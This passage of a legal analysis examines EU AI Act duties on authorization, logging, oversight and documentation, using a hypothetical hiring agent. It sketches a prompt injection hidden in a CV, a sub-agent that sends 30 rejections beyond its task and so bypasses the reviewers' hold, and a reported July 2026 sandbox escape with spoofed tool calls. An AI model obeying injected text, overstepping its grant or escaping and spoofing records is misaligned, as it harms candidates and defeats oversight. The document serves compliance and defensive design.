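The last premise is almost certainly true of questions about whether a delegation was valid at a given time. By Janssen's test, for example, a bare log can't show whether the head of recruitment's delegation was valid at 09:41 on 15 February.

Article 14 more broadly requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. An employer can show this with evidence about the arrangement as a whole, just as a company uses fire drills and alarm tests to show that it can evacuate its building. For the recruitment agent, that evidence consists of a written assignment of roles, a duty rota, a trial stop, the results of the daily sample of 200 cases and the number of planted mistakes that the reviewers caught.

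Tests of this kind have no official standing yet. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias is an open challenge, and testing these requirements is likely to be complex. An employer that relies on samples can't be sure that an authority will accept its method.

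The same uncertainty affects records of individual decisions, such as 4,000 hurried approvals a day. Janssen, whose argument most supports the strict reading, concedes that the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness", and that a suitable record may be incomplete, falsely labelled or produced in bad faith.

Random samples do require a log entry for each rejection, but the entry doesn't have to name the person who authorized it.

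### What follows from the biometric rules

The Act requires names for biometric matches but not for other uses. When a law states a duty only for specific cases, lawyers commonly infer that the legislators did not intend it elsewhere. The inference is strong here because the special rules would be largely unnecessary if Articles 12 and 14 already required named decisions for every high-risk system.

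The best reply relies on the words "at a minimum" in Article 12(3). On this view, the biometric rules set minimum requirements for an especially intrusive use and leave other uses to the general standards. Those standards require logs to provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and oversight to match its risks and autonomy. An agent that can do irreversible harm might therefore need named approvals even though no paragraph mentions them. This reading is plausible, but it supports a duty only where the risk calls for one, not for every action of every agent.

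It also fits the Act's approach of setting outcomes and leaving the architecture to organizations. Nannini and colleagues write that the Act regulates "AI systems, not architectural patterns", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that only one kind of infrastructure can meet its requirements.

The narrower reading therefore describes the law better. Under it, people must be able to oversee the agent effectively, and the employer must assign competent people to do so, monitor the agent and keep the logs. Neither company has a general duty to record who authorized each action.

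An agent provider can still make much of the strict reading binding on its customers through its instructions for use. If the instructions require a named manager to approve the criteria for each vacancy and the system to store that approval, the employer must comply under Article 26(1). No authority has yet had to choose between the readings in a case about a hiring tool, because the high-risk duties don't apply to these tools until December 2027.

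### Following authority from a person to a tool

An employer may want to record authorization whatever the Act requires, for example to settle an internal dispute or to find out which setting caused a mistake. Surapani and colleagues set out what the record has to connect. They use the term "principal" for anyone or anything whose authority or accountability matters to an action, and they arrange principals in five layers:

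- the human user, here the head of recruitment
- the operator, here the employer that configures the agent and gives it access
- the main agent, which plans the work
- sub-agents, such as one that reads CVs and one that sends e-mail
- the tools, such as the applicant database and the mail server.

Candidates also belong to the top layer because the data are theirs. Authority should narrow as it passes down the layers, so that a sub-agent never has more than the agent that called it.

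Surapani and colleagues propose checking an agent's authority each time it calls a tool, instead of once when somebody switches it on. Before the mail server sends a rejection, the system would establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task, through which grants and within which limits. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

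A valid chain of grants isn't enough if someone outside the chain prompted the action. Suppose a candidate hides a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to reject all other applicants. The agent has a valid delegation to send rejections, so a check of the delegation alone would let the e-mails through. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a second record that tracks where information came from. It would show that the instruction came from a CV, and a candidate has no right to instruct the agent.

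The agent also needs its own identity at the end of the authorization chain. If it logs in with the head of recruitment's account, the mail server will record every rejection as sent by the head of recruitment, including those no person saw. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving the agent credentials only for the action it is about to take, and logging whether a user or the AI system initiated that action.

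Limits must also work when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. The model may ignore a line in its prompt such as "never delete applications", or a hidden instruction may override it. Nannini and colleagues would instead leave the delete function out of the agent's connection to the database.

### A signed mandate for the recruitment agent

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes turning a standing delegation into a signed digital document. The design follows the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, by which one person acts in the name and on behalf of another. A mandate for the recruitment agent might contain the following:

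| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person who delegates | P | Head of recruitment, with a verified identity |
| Agent | A | Recruitment agent, version 4.2, with its own key |
| Grants | Σ | Send rejections below 55 points automatically, at most 500 in total; send those from 55 to 59 only after a recruiter confirms |
| Conditions | Γ | Weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, only to fill vacancy 118 |
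| Validity | V | 7 February to 31 March 2028 |
| Further delegation | D | One level of sub-agents |
| Signature | σ<sub>P</sub> | Digital signature of the head of recruitment |

A separate proxy program sits between the agent and its tools. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. For each call, the proxy checks the signatures, dates, conditions, limits and quotas. It then permits the call if a matching grant has the class "auto", asks a person if the class is "confirm", and otherwise refuses. No language model takes part in that decision. The log entry refers to the exact mandate and shows the result of each condition check. This would supply most of the information about delegated authority that Janssen finds missing from a bare log.

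As Racioppi writes the rule, one matching "auto" grant is enough to permit a call, even if another grant puts the same call in the class "forbid". Whoever drafts the mandate could therefore unintentionally cancel a specific ban on certain e-mails by adding a broad grant such as "send e-mail automatically".

The proxy also accepts the agent's score without checking it. If the agent misreads a CV and reports 41 points instead of 75, the call still satisfies every condition. Racioppi acknowledges that the constraints bound "authority", not "judgment".

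**Delegation to sub-agents** follows a simple mathematical rule. A new mandate, with parts Σ′, Γ′ and V′, is valid only if

Σ′ ⊆ Σ,  Γ′ ⊇ Γ,  V′ ⊆ V.

The sub-agent may receive only grants that the main agent already has, must observe at least the same conditions, and can't keep its authority for longer than the main agent does. An action that needs confirmation still needs it when a sub-agent performs it. To check a sub-agent's call, the proxy verifies every mandate in the chain up to the head of recruitment.

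A **revocation** is another signed document. The proxy has to receive it in time, so it refuses all calls if its list of revocations is older than a set limit. With a ten-minute limit, an agent could still send rejections for up to ten minutes after the head of recruitment withdraws the mandate.

The person who delegated can also later approve an action that the proxy refused or held. The approval adds a new signed record and leaves the old entry unchanged, so an authority can see that the approval came afterwards. Racioppi concedes that it is an open question whether a court would treat any of these documents as legal acts of delegation.

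### Linking the record to the result

A mandate shows what the agent was allowed to do. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a system that, once the work is complete, signs a statement linking the result to the logs of every agent session that contributed to it. Kainan and Hershman, from the software company JFrog, designed this record for programming, where several sessions may contribute to one change in a program. The same format can cover other business processes, so an employer could produce one statement for each vacancy it fills.

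The statement must name an "owner", the user accountable for the process, but naming the people who reviewed it is optional. A valid statement can therefore identify the person accountable for 300 rejections without showing that anybody approved them. An employer that wants proof of review has to make the reviewer field compulsory, for example by having the mail system hold rejections until the statement names a reviewer.

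Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature, like other tamper evidence, does not guarantee that the statement is true or complete, or prevent somebody from deleting it.

An agent's own account of its actions is weaker evidence than a record from the mail server, which is a reason to keep such records out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, and an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That was an extreme case, and a hiring agent is unlikely to behave the same way.

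There are no published test results for either system. Kainan and Hershman describe components but don't report on their operation, and Mandato is still being built. Racioppi sets targets instead. In 95% of automatic decisions, the proxy should add at most 5% to the time a tool typically takes, or 20 milliseconds for a tool that needs 400. The log should contain every call, even when parts of the system fail, and an outsider should be able to verify a log of a million records on ordinary hardware. The recruitment agent, at 80,000 recorded actions a day, would produce a million records in less than two weeks.

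Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. It would be worth adding the share of bad actions they refuse, since people readily approved dangerous requests in the experiments on coding agents. Surapani and colleagues likewise consider enforcement while agents run an unsolved problem, along with limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions.

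### Four rejections

Suppose a technician connects the agent to the whole applicant database, and it starts work on a vacancy that no manager has released to it. It rejects a candidate for a nursing post who has no nursing licence. The rejection is plainly correct, but on the strict reading the employer is still in breach, because it can't show that anyone with authority made any decision about the action.

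On the narrower reading, the missing authorization is not a breach in itself. An authority would ask whether the assigned reviewers were monitoring the agent's work on this vacancy and could have stopped it. If they saw the vacancy on their display and included it in their sample, the employer has probably complied, unless the instructions for use require a manager to release each vacancy. If nobody knew that the agent was working on it, the employer has probably failed to monitor the agent, which is a breach on either reading.

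A properly authorized rejection can still be wrong. Candidate 2,317 has six years' experience of planning shifts, but it is listed on the CV as "rostering". The agent finds "no experience of shift planning" and awards 41 points. The mandate is valid and the score is below the cut-off, so the rejection goes out after the 24-hour hold.

Both readings lead to the same result here. The record of authority is complete, so there is no breach on that account, but that doesn't make the rejection right. One mistake also doesn't prove that the agent falls short of the appropriate level of accuracy the Act requires. If the agent regularly fails to recognise "rostering", its provider has a problem with output quality. The record then helps the employer trace the error to the agent's reading of CVs rather than to the cut-off that the head of recruitment chose.

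Suppose the head of recruitment signs a blanket approval that lets the agent reject anyone it considers unsuitable, for any vacancy, until further notice. Every rejection now has a named authorizer. The approval would still fail the test that Nannini and colleagues propose, because nobody has matched the level of oversight to the risk of the action, and a candidate who scores 59 points gets no more oversight than one who scores 12.

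Under the narrower reading, the arrangement may be lawful despite the careless wording if, after the signature, trained reviewers examine a sample every day and can stop the agent. If the signature is the only human involvement, the employer has breached its duties to assign oversight and to monitor.

Better-drafted rules help only if people apply them well, and the consumers in Yan's experiment often did not. The employer could limit the delegation to one vacancy and a fixed period, and send only borderline candidates to a person. If 5% of the 4,000 daily applications scored between 55 and 59 points, the two reviewers would have 200 cases a day. At 216 seconds per case, they would have no time left to review a random sample as well, so the employer would need a narrower band or a third reviewer.

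A sub-agent can exceed its grant. Suppose the main agent asks a mail sub-agent to acknowledge new applications. The sub-agent uses the company's general mail account, finds 30 draft rejections in the same folder and sends them too, before the 24-hour hold is over. It had technical permission to send all these emails, but its task covered only the acknowledgements.

On the strict reading, this is a clear breach, since no person's decision covers the 30 e-mails. The narrower reading probably leads to the same conclusion, because the hold was the reviewers' chance to override the agent and the sub-agent removed it. The oversight measure therefore did not work for these candidates. The provider can't argue that the sub-agent is a separate and harmless mail tool, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat the agent's linked parts as one system.

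Which company is at fault depends on who gave the sub-agent its access. If the software firm designed it to use a general mail account, the product is defective. If the instructions for use called for a restricted account but the employer's technician connected the general one to save time, the employer didn't follow the instructions. Under Racioppi's rule, the sub-agent's mandate would have covered only acknowledgements, and the proxy would have blocked all 30 rejections and logged each attempt.

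## Organizational evidence: risk files, quality management and incident reports

The 30 early rejections may be the fault of the software firm or the employer, depending partly on documents that predate the e-mails: the design of the mail sub-agent, its test reports and the instructions the employer received. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare most of these documents before selling it. Several concern the company rather than its product.

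The table lists the main documents for the recruitment agent. It is based on Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Document | Who prepares it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file (Article 9) | Agent provider | From development onwards, with regular updates |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Agent provider | Before the sale |
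| Supplier agreement (Article 25(4)) | Agent provider and model provider | No date in the Act; in practice before the agent provider assesses its system |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Agent provider | Before the sale, with later updates |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | Agent provider | Before the sale, as part of the technical documentation |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Agent provider | After the conformity assessment |
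| Registration (Article 49) | Agent provider; public authorities also register their use | Before the sale; before use |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Before the first use |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Agent provider | Usually within 15 days |

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider of an agent first sold in December 2027 must keep them until December 2037, even if it stops selling the agent after two years. National law determines how authorities can get the documents if the provider goes bankrupt.

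### Risk management

Article 9 requires the agent provider to run a risk management system throughout the agent's life. The Act defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using the hiring agent to pick staff for redundancy. It must then choose measures to address the risks and repeat the process as monitoring data arrive from customers.

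An agent can do harm in more ways than a program that only displays a score, because it acts on other systems. Nannini and colleagues therefore regard the provider's basic task as making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. For hiring agents, they list connections to applicant-tracking software, calendars, e-mail and the internal personnel database. Such an inventory would have shown that the mail sub-agent could reach the folder with the draft rejections.

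The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives the deployer information and training. In the case of the 30 e-mails, the design measure would be a mail account that can send only acknowledgements. An instruction in the manual to connect a restricted account is a weaker measure. So even if the employer's technician ignored that instruction, an authority could ask the provider why its software accepted the general account.

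Article 9 also requires the risk file to cover unauthorized actions, but only those that could foreseeably harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. A sub-agent that can bypass the reviewers' 24-hour hold clearly could cause such harm. The provider then has to choose a measure to address the risk, document it and, if the employer has to apply it, describe it in the instructions for use. For an agent outside biometrics, Article 9 is probably the Act's firmest basis for requiring authorization controls, though it covers only the actions that the risk analysis identifies.

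The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set a limit or specify who makes the judgement, so the provider initially does. If a provider accepted wrong rejections for up to 2% of applications, a system handling 4,000 applications a day could wrongly reject up to 80 people a day.

Before selling the agent, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 26 of 1,000 test applications and fails because this 2.6% error rate is above the threshold. The provider can improve the agent or raise the threshold to 3%, but the dates in the file will show that any increase came after the test result.

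A harmonised standard could narrow this freedom. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the drafters finalised the risk management standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry. The draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. Nannini and colleagues add that the draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks.

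### Technical documentation and quality management

The technical documentation must demonstrate that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, including the agent's general logic, what it optimises for, how it interacts with other software, and which human oversight measures it needs. The documentation must also cover the trade-offs the designers made to meet the requirements. For example, if they chose a less accurate way of scoring CVs because recruiters could understand it more easily, they should record that decision.

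The Act requires the responsible persons to date and sign all test reports, and the declaration of conformity must give the name and function of whoever signed it. An authority can learn from these signatures who at the software firm vouched for the agent, but not who at the employer allowed it to reject candidate 2,317.

The quality management system describes how the company works. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on at least thirteen subjects, including design, testing, data management, changes to the AI system, incident reporting and contact with authorities. Another subject is an accountability framework, which sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the others. At the software firm, the head of product might approve a switch to a new language model, an engineer might sign the test reports, and a named lawyer might report incidents.

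Article 17 does not expressly require a signature for each of these decisions. But if a firm's own procedure requires one and the firm can't produce it, the firm will struggle to show that it follows its quality management system. This is the closest the provider's duties come to an authorization record, and it covers changes to the agent, not the agent's actions.

The Omnibus, the EU's amending regulation, made some of this work easier for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category, may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Recital 28 of the Omnibus extends a simplified way of setting up quality management from microenterprises to all SMEs. A software firm with 60 employees could probably use both, which should save it time and consultants' fees, but Article 17 still requires the rigour needed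 to make the agent comply.

### Suppliers, registration and monitoring

The agent provider did not train the model, so it can't complete its file alone and depends on the written agreement with its suppliers under Article 25(4). The AI Office may recommend free, voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services and components. A sensible agreement would also require the model provider to give notice before changing the model, since the agent's test reports may not hold for the new version.

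Before the sale, the provider must register itself and the agent in the EU database. The entry includes the agent's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration of conformity, and the instructions for use. Entries for areas such as law enforcement and migration go in a non-public section, but a hiring agent's entry should be public, so a journalist or a rejected candidate should be able to look up which oversight measures the provider prescribed.

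After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as the agent is in use. Customers hold much of that data. If one employer's reviewers find two wrong rejections in every 200 cases and another's find ten, the provider can learn about its agent from the difference only if both employers share their figures. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Because that phrase is vague, the provider should put a reporting schedule in the contract.

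Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems. For the recruitment agent, that would include the writing assistants that candidates use. If CVs polished by one popular assistant start to score ten points higher than equally good CVs written without it, the ranking partly reflects which candidates used that assistant, even though the agent itself has not changed.

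The original Act would have given providers a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 justifies the change as giving providers flexibility. A provider that waits for the template will have three months to write its plan before the high-risk duties start.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

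Most of the documents so far come from the provider, which doesn't know how a particular customer will use the agent. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on the people concerned before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers:

- public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for almost all Annex III uses (critical infrastructure is the exception)
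- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

The private employer in the example therefore does not have to carry out an assessment for its hiring agent, but a city council using the same agent does. A bank would have to carry one out for its credit-scoring system but normally not for its hiring agent. A private hospital may have to carry one out even when it uses the agent to hire accountants, because it probably provides a public service and the text does not limit the duty to systems used for that service.

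The assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often the deployer will use it, the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in the instructions for use. For example, the council might write that two trained reviewers check 200 applications a day during the 24-hour hold.

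Finally, the deployer has to set out what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The council, for example, could name the office that receives complaints from rejected candidates and the person who decides on them, and state whether the post stays open in the meantime. The article requires the deployer to describe these arrangements but doesn't set standards for them, such as a deadline for answering a complaint.

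The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one from the provider, and must update the assessment when something changes. According to an online copy of *Article 27* as amended by the Omnibus, deployers may also refer to or include the relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of rewriting them.

Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template in November 2026, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office drew it up with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the structure of the list in Article 27. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed document to the market surveillance authority. The authority will receive this document automatically, but it has to ask for the provider's risk file.

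ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on the assessments. The Commission has since opened a consultation, though on a finished draft, and added a draft explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment and when.

Limiting the duty largely to public services makes some sense. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), emphasises the effects of AI in decisions about public benefits and asylum, which people can't obtain elsewhere. But the limit leads to odd results in recruitment. A village council that uses the agent for ten applications a year must carry out an assessment, but a private employer that uses it for 4,000 a day does not have to. The private employer will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment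 under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not require it to describe its oversight or complaint arrangements to an authority in advance.

### Serious incidents

When something goes wrong, the provider may have to report it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
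- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring agent is most likely to cause the third of these results, an infringement of fundamental rights law. Rejecting women because of their sex, for example, breaches EU equality law. The other three results must involve death or something "serious", but the text sets no such threshold for this one, so a literal reading makes even one discriminatory rejection a serious incident.

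The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. It is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. Systematic discrimination by an agent that employers use across Europe could fall under the two-day deadline. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

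An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. If the incident infringes fundamental rights law, the national authority informs the bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.

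The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agent with a memory may overwrite its notes simply by continuing to work, so the provider should copy the memory and settings before doing anything else.

It is often unclear when a company "becomes aware" of discrimination that shows up only in statistics. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance. The draft covers awareness, causation and what makes an incident serious. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank that already includes the Omnibus dates, still lists the guidance as a draft. The reporting duty for Annex III systems applies from 2 December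 2027, so the Commission has time to finish the guidance.

### An unauthorized action that harms nobody

Suppose the 30 rejections that the sub-agent sent too early were all correct. The sub-agent acted outside its task and bypassed the reviewers, but no qualified candidate lost a job. This is probably not a serious incident, because the definition lists harmful results, and lack of authorization is not one of them.

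A breach of the AI Act's oversight rules is arguably a serious incident in itself, because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights and its oversight rules could therefore count as obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". On that reading, however, almost any breach of the high-risk rules would be a serious incident, even an incomplete log, and the carefully limited list of serious incidents would no longer serve its purpose.

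Data-protection law offers a better argument for reporting. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, and it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. If the hold was the only point at which a person could influence the decision, sending the e-mails early may have infringed the GDPR even though every rejection was correct. The agent that read salary files on behalf of a junior recruiter may also have caused an infringement. An action can therefore be reportable even if it is harmless in the everyday sense.

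Even if the action is not reportable, the provider may have to act under Article 20. A provider that has reason to believe its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers concerned. A sub-agent that can bypass the hold gives the provider good reason to believe this. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authority. Otherwise, the event stays in the provider's monitoring records, which an authority will see only if it asks for them, because the Act has no general duty to report near misses.

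### How far the duties reach beyond output quality

The table sorts the main duties for high-risk systems. A duty counts as mixed if it concerns both the quality of results and how people control the system or answer for it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and bias checks (Article 10) | Provider | Output quality | Aims at unbiased results |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Output quality | Sets requirements for performance |
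| Relevant input data (Article 26(4)) | Deployer | Output quality | Poor input leads to poor results |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Mixed | Covers errors and uncontrolled actions |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Mixed | Contains test results and oversight measures |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Mixed | Helps to find errors and to trace events |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Mixed | Checks all requirements during use |
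| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Mixed | Harm triggers a duty to answer for it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Mixed | Covers harm, oversight and complaints |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Governance | People must be able to intervene |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Governance | Assigns procedures and responsibilities |
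| Supplier agreement (Article 25(4)) | Provider and suppliers | Governance | Secures access and information |
| Keeping documents and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer | Governance | Preserves evidence |
| Registration (Article 49) | Provider | Governance | Makes the system known |
| Assigned overseers and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Governance | People must watch the system |

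Twelve of the fifteen duties cover more than output quality. This classification involves some judgement, since quality management also covers testing and could count as mixed, but reclassifying it would not change the count. A software firm with a faultless agent would break the law if it had no risk file, no accountability framework and no monitoring plan. An employer using that agent would also break the law if it assigned nobody to oversee it.

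The Act therefore requires evidence of much more than output quality, but mostly about the system and the company. Organizations must prove that they assessed the agent, assigned responsibilities, made intervention possible and monitored what happened. None of the fifteen duties expressly requires organizations to name the person who authorized an individual rejection.

### Self-assessment and the paperwork objection

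For most Annex III systems, including all hiring tools, the provider checks its own compliance through the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to check whether the agent meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the agent's development and the monitoring plan match the documentation. If satisfied, the provider signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

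All three steps can take place at a desk. Under Annex VII, a notified body that assesses a biometric system can also demand further evidence, run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, and return for periodic audits. The Commission can extend this procedure to hiring tools, but has to consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Critics can object that this produces paperwork without safety. The same company identifies the risks, decides which are acceptable, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and approves the result. Good lawyers could help a firm with a poor agent produce a better file than a firm that has a good agent but no lawyers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups make a related complaint about the most advanced AI models. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and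 that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

Defenders can reply that the file makes a company's claims specific enough to check. An authority that suspects discrimination can repeat a test, compare the result with the declared accuracy and ask the person who signed the report to explain any difference. Without the file, it would have to gather all the evidence itself. Having to sign may also make that person look more closely beforehand. But this works only if authorities open some of the files, and a provider that doesn't expect an inspection has less reason to be careful.

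No provider has had to complete the procedure yet, so nobody can test which side is right about hiring tools. The indirect evidence somewhat favours the critics. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, participants followed the biased AI system as readily as the fair one despite a warning. A provider could still list such a warning as a measure against bias in a risk file that would look complete.

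Buscemi and colleagues found that organizations often struggle to turn the Act's abstract duties into verifiable checks. Their own proposal shows that the difficulty is greatest for oversight. Five of its seven robustness checks test how the system behaves, for example through simulated attacks, but none of its oversight checks do. The paperwork objection is therefore strongest against the governance duties, which go further beyond output quality than any other part of the Act.

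Article 9(6) of the AI Act requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all the requirements in the same section, including human oversight. A provider that has confirmed its stop button exists, but hasn't tested whether recruiters notice a wrong rejection in time to intervene, has arguably not finished its tests. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but an authority could ask for signed and dated results.

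## Who can demand the evidence and what they can do without it

The software firm would normally have to show those test results to a national market surveillance authority. The employer answers to the same kind of authority for its reviewers and logs. The AI Office takes the national authority's place for some providers. Equality bodies can also obtain the files. A missing document is sometimes a breach in itself, though a missing record of who authorized a rejection usually isn't. Not having that record still makes a company harder to defend and can affect the size of a fine.

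### Who supervises whom

Member states choose their market surveillance authorities, but the Act specifies what kind of body is responsible for some AI systems. The table is based on Articles 74 and 75 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

| AI system | Authority for the provider | Authority for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |
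| Recruitment agent and model from the same company or group | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer belongs to that group |
| Candidate ranking built into a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority, unless the deployer belongs to the provider's group |
| Credit scoring that a bank develops and uses | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| AI in a medical device | Normally the medical device authority | Normally the medical device authority |
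| AI for deciding asylum claims | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body |

The ordinary market surveillance authority oversees an AI agent that a bank uses for hiring, because the financial supervisor covers only AI systems directly connected with financial services. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the authority for the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *market surveillance authorities under ai act*.

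The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave the AI Office much of its role. The original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. The Omnibus made this authority exclusive and extended it to systems whose model comes from another company in the provider's group, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

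ChatGPT now falls under the AI Office on both grounds. OpenAI makes both the system and the model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank candidates still answers to its national authority.

One rejection can therefore involve two supervisors. If the model company sells its own hiring agent, the AI Office examines how the company designed the 24-hour hold, and the national authority examines whether the employer's reviewers used it. A national authority that suspects the provider can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it takes the full four months, the employer could normally have deleted any log entry that was more than two months old when the authority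 sent the request.

Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended text, they request information from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. The right covers only information and documentation that exist under the Act, so it may not cover an approval record that an employer keeps voluntarily. Recital 36 of the Omnibus preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to question a company directly. Such powers matter most in a country that has not designated a market surveillance authority, because an equality body there would otherwise have nobody to ask.

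### An inquiry into the recruitment agent

Suppose that in May 2028 a national authority notices that most complaints about the agent come from women. To open an evaluation under Article 79, it needs sufficient reason to consider that the agent presents a risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the Act takes this concept of risk from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, and applies it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A pattern of complaints about discrimination should be enough. A serious-incident report might also be enough, as might a tip from an employee, whom EU whistle-blower rules protect.

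An agent that can send rejections before the reviewers see them is a better reason to investigate than a missing signature, which would probably not be enough by itself because it harms no candidate.

The authority writes to the software firm first and must give reasons for its request, so the firm could challenge an unexplained demand for all its files. Under Articles 16(k) and 21, the firm must then show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements and hand over the documentation and any logs it controls. The authority separately asks the employer for its logs, duty rotas and sampling results, and the employer must cooperate under Article 26(12).

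Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the agent, as far as it needs them. The provider may have to let the authority work with the data remotely through a technical interface. With this access, the authority could rerun the firm's 1,000 test applications to check the reported error rate. It could also compare the error rates for men and women, which the firm may not have done.

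The law is more protective of source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet both of these conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the agent meets the high-risk requirements.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

For the 30 early e-mails, the code could show whether the hold applies to every route the agent can use to send mail. The code would be less useful for investigating discrimination, because the language model reads and scores the CVs, and its behaviour cannot be worked out from the agent's code. Running more test applications would probably reveal more about discrimination.

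If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model despite all appropriate efforts, it may ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). The AI Office must then, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant. This procedure partly makes up for a software firm's weak contract with its model supplier, but only once an investigation has stalled.

The evaluation covers every duty the Act attaches to the system, not just those in the complaint, so a complaint about discrimination can lead to a finding about logs. Where fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must inform the equality body and cooperate with it.

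If the authority finds a breach, it must order the relevant operator to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under other EU product law. An operator could give the mail sub-agent a restricted account in that time, but could hardly replace the model, repeat the tests and update the technical documentation, so for a serious fault the order may mean taking the agent off the market. The employer is also an operator, so the authority could order it to appoint the reviewers it lacks.

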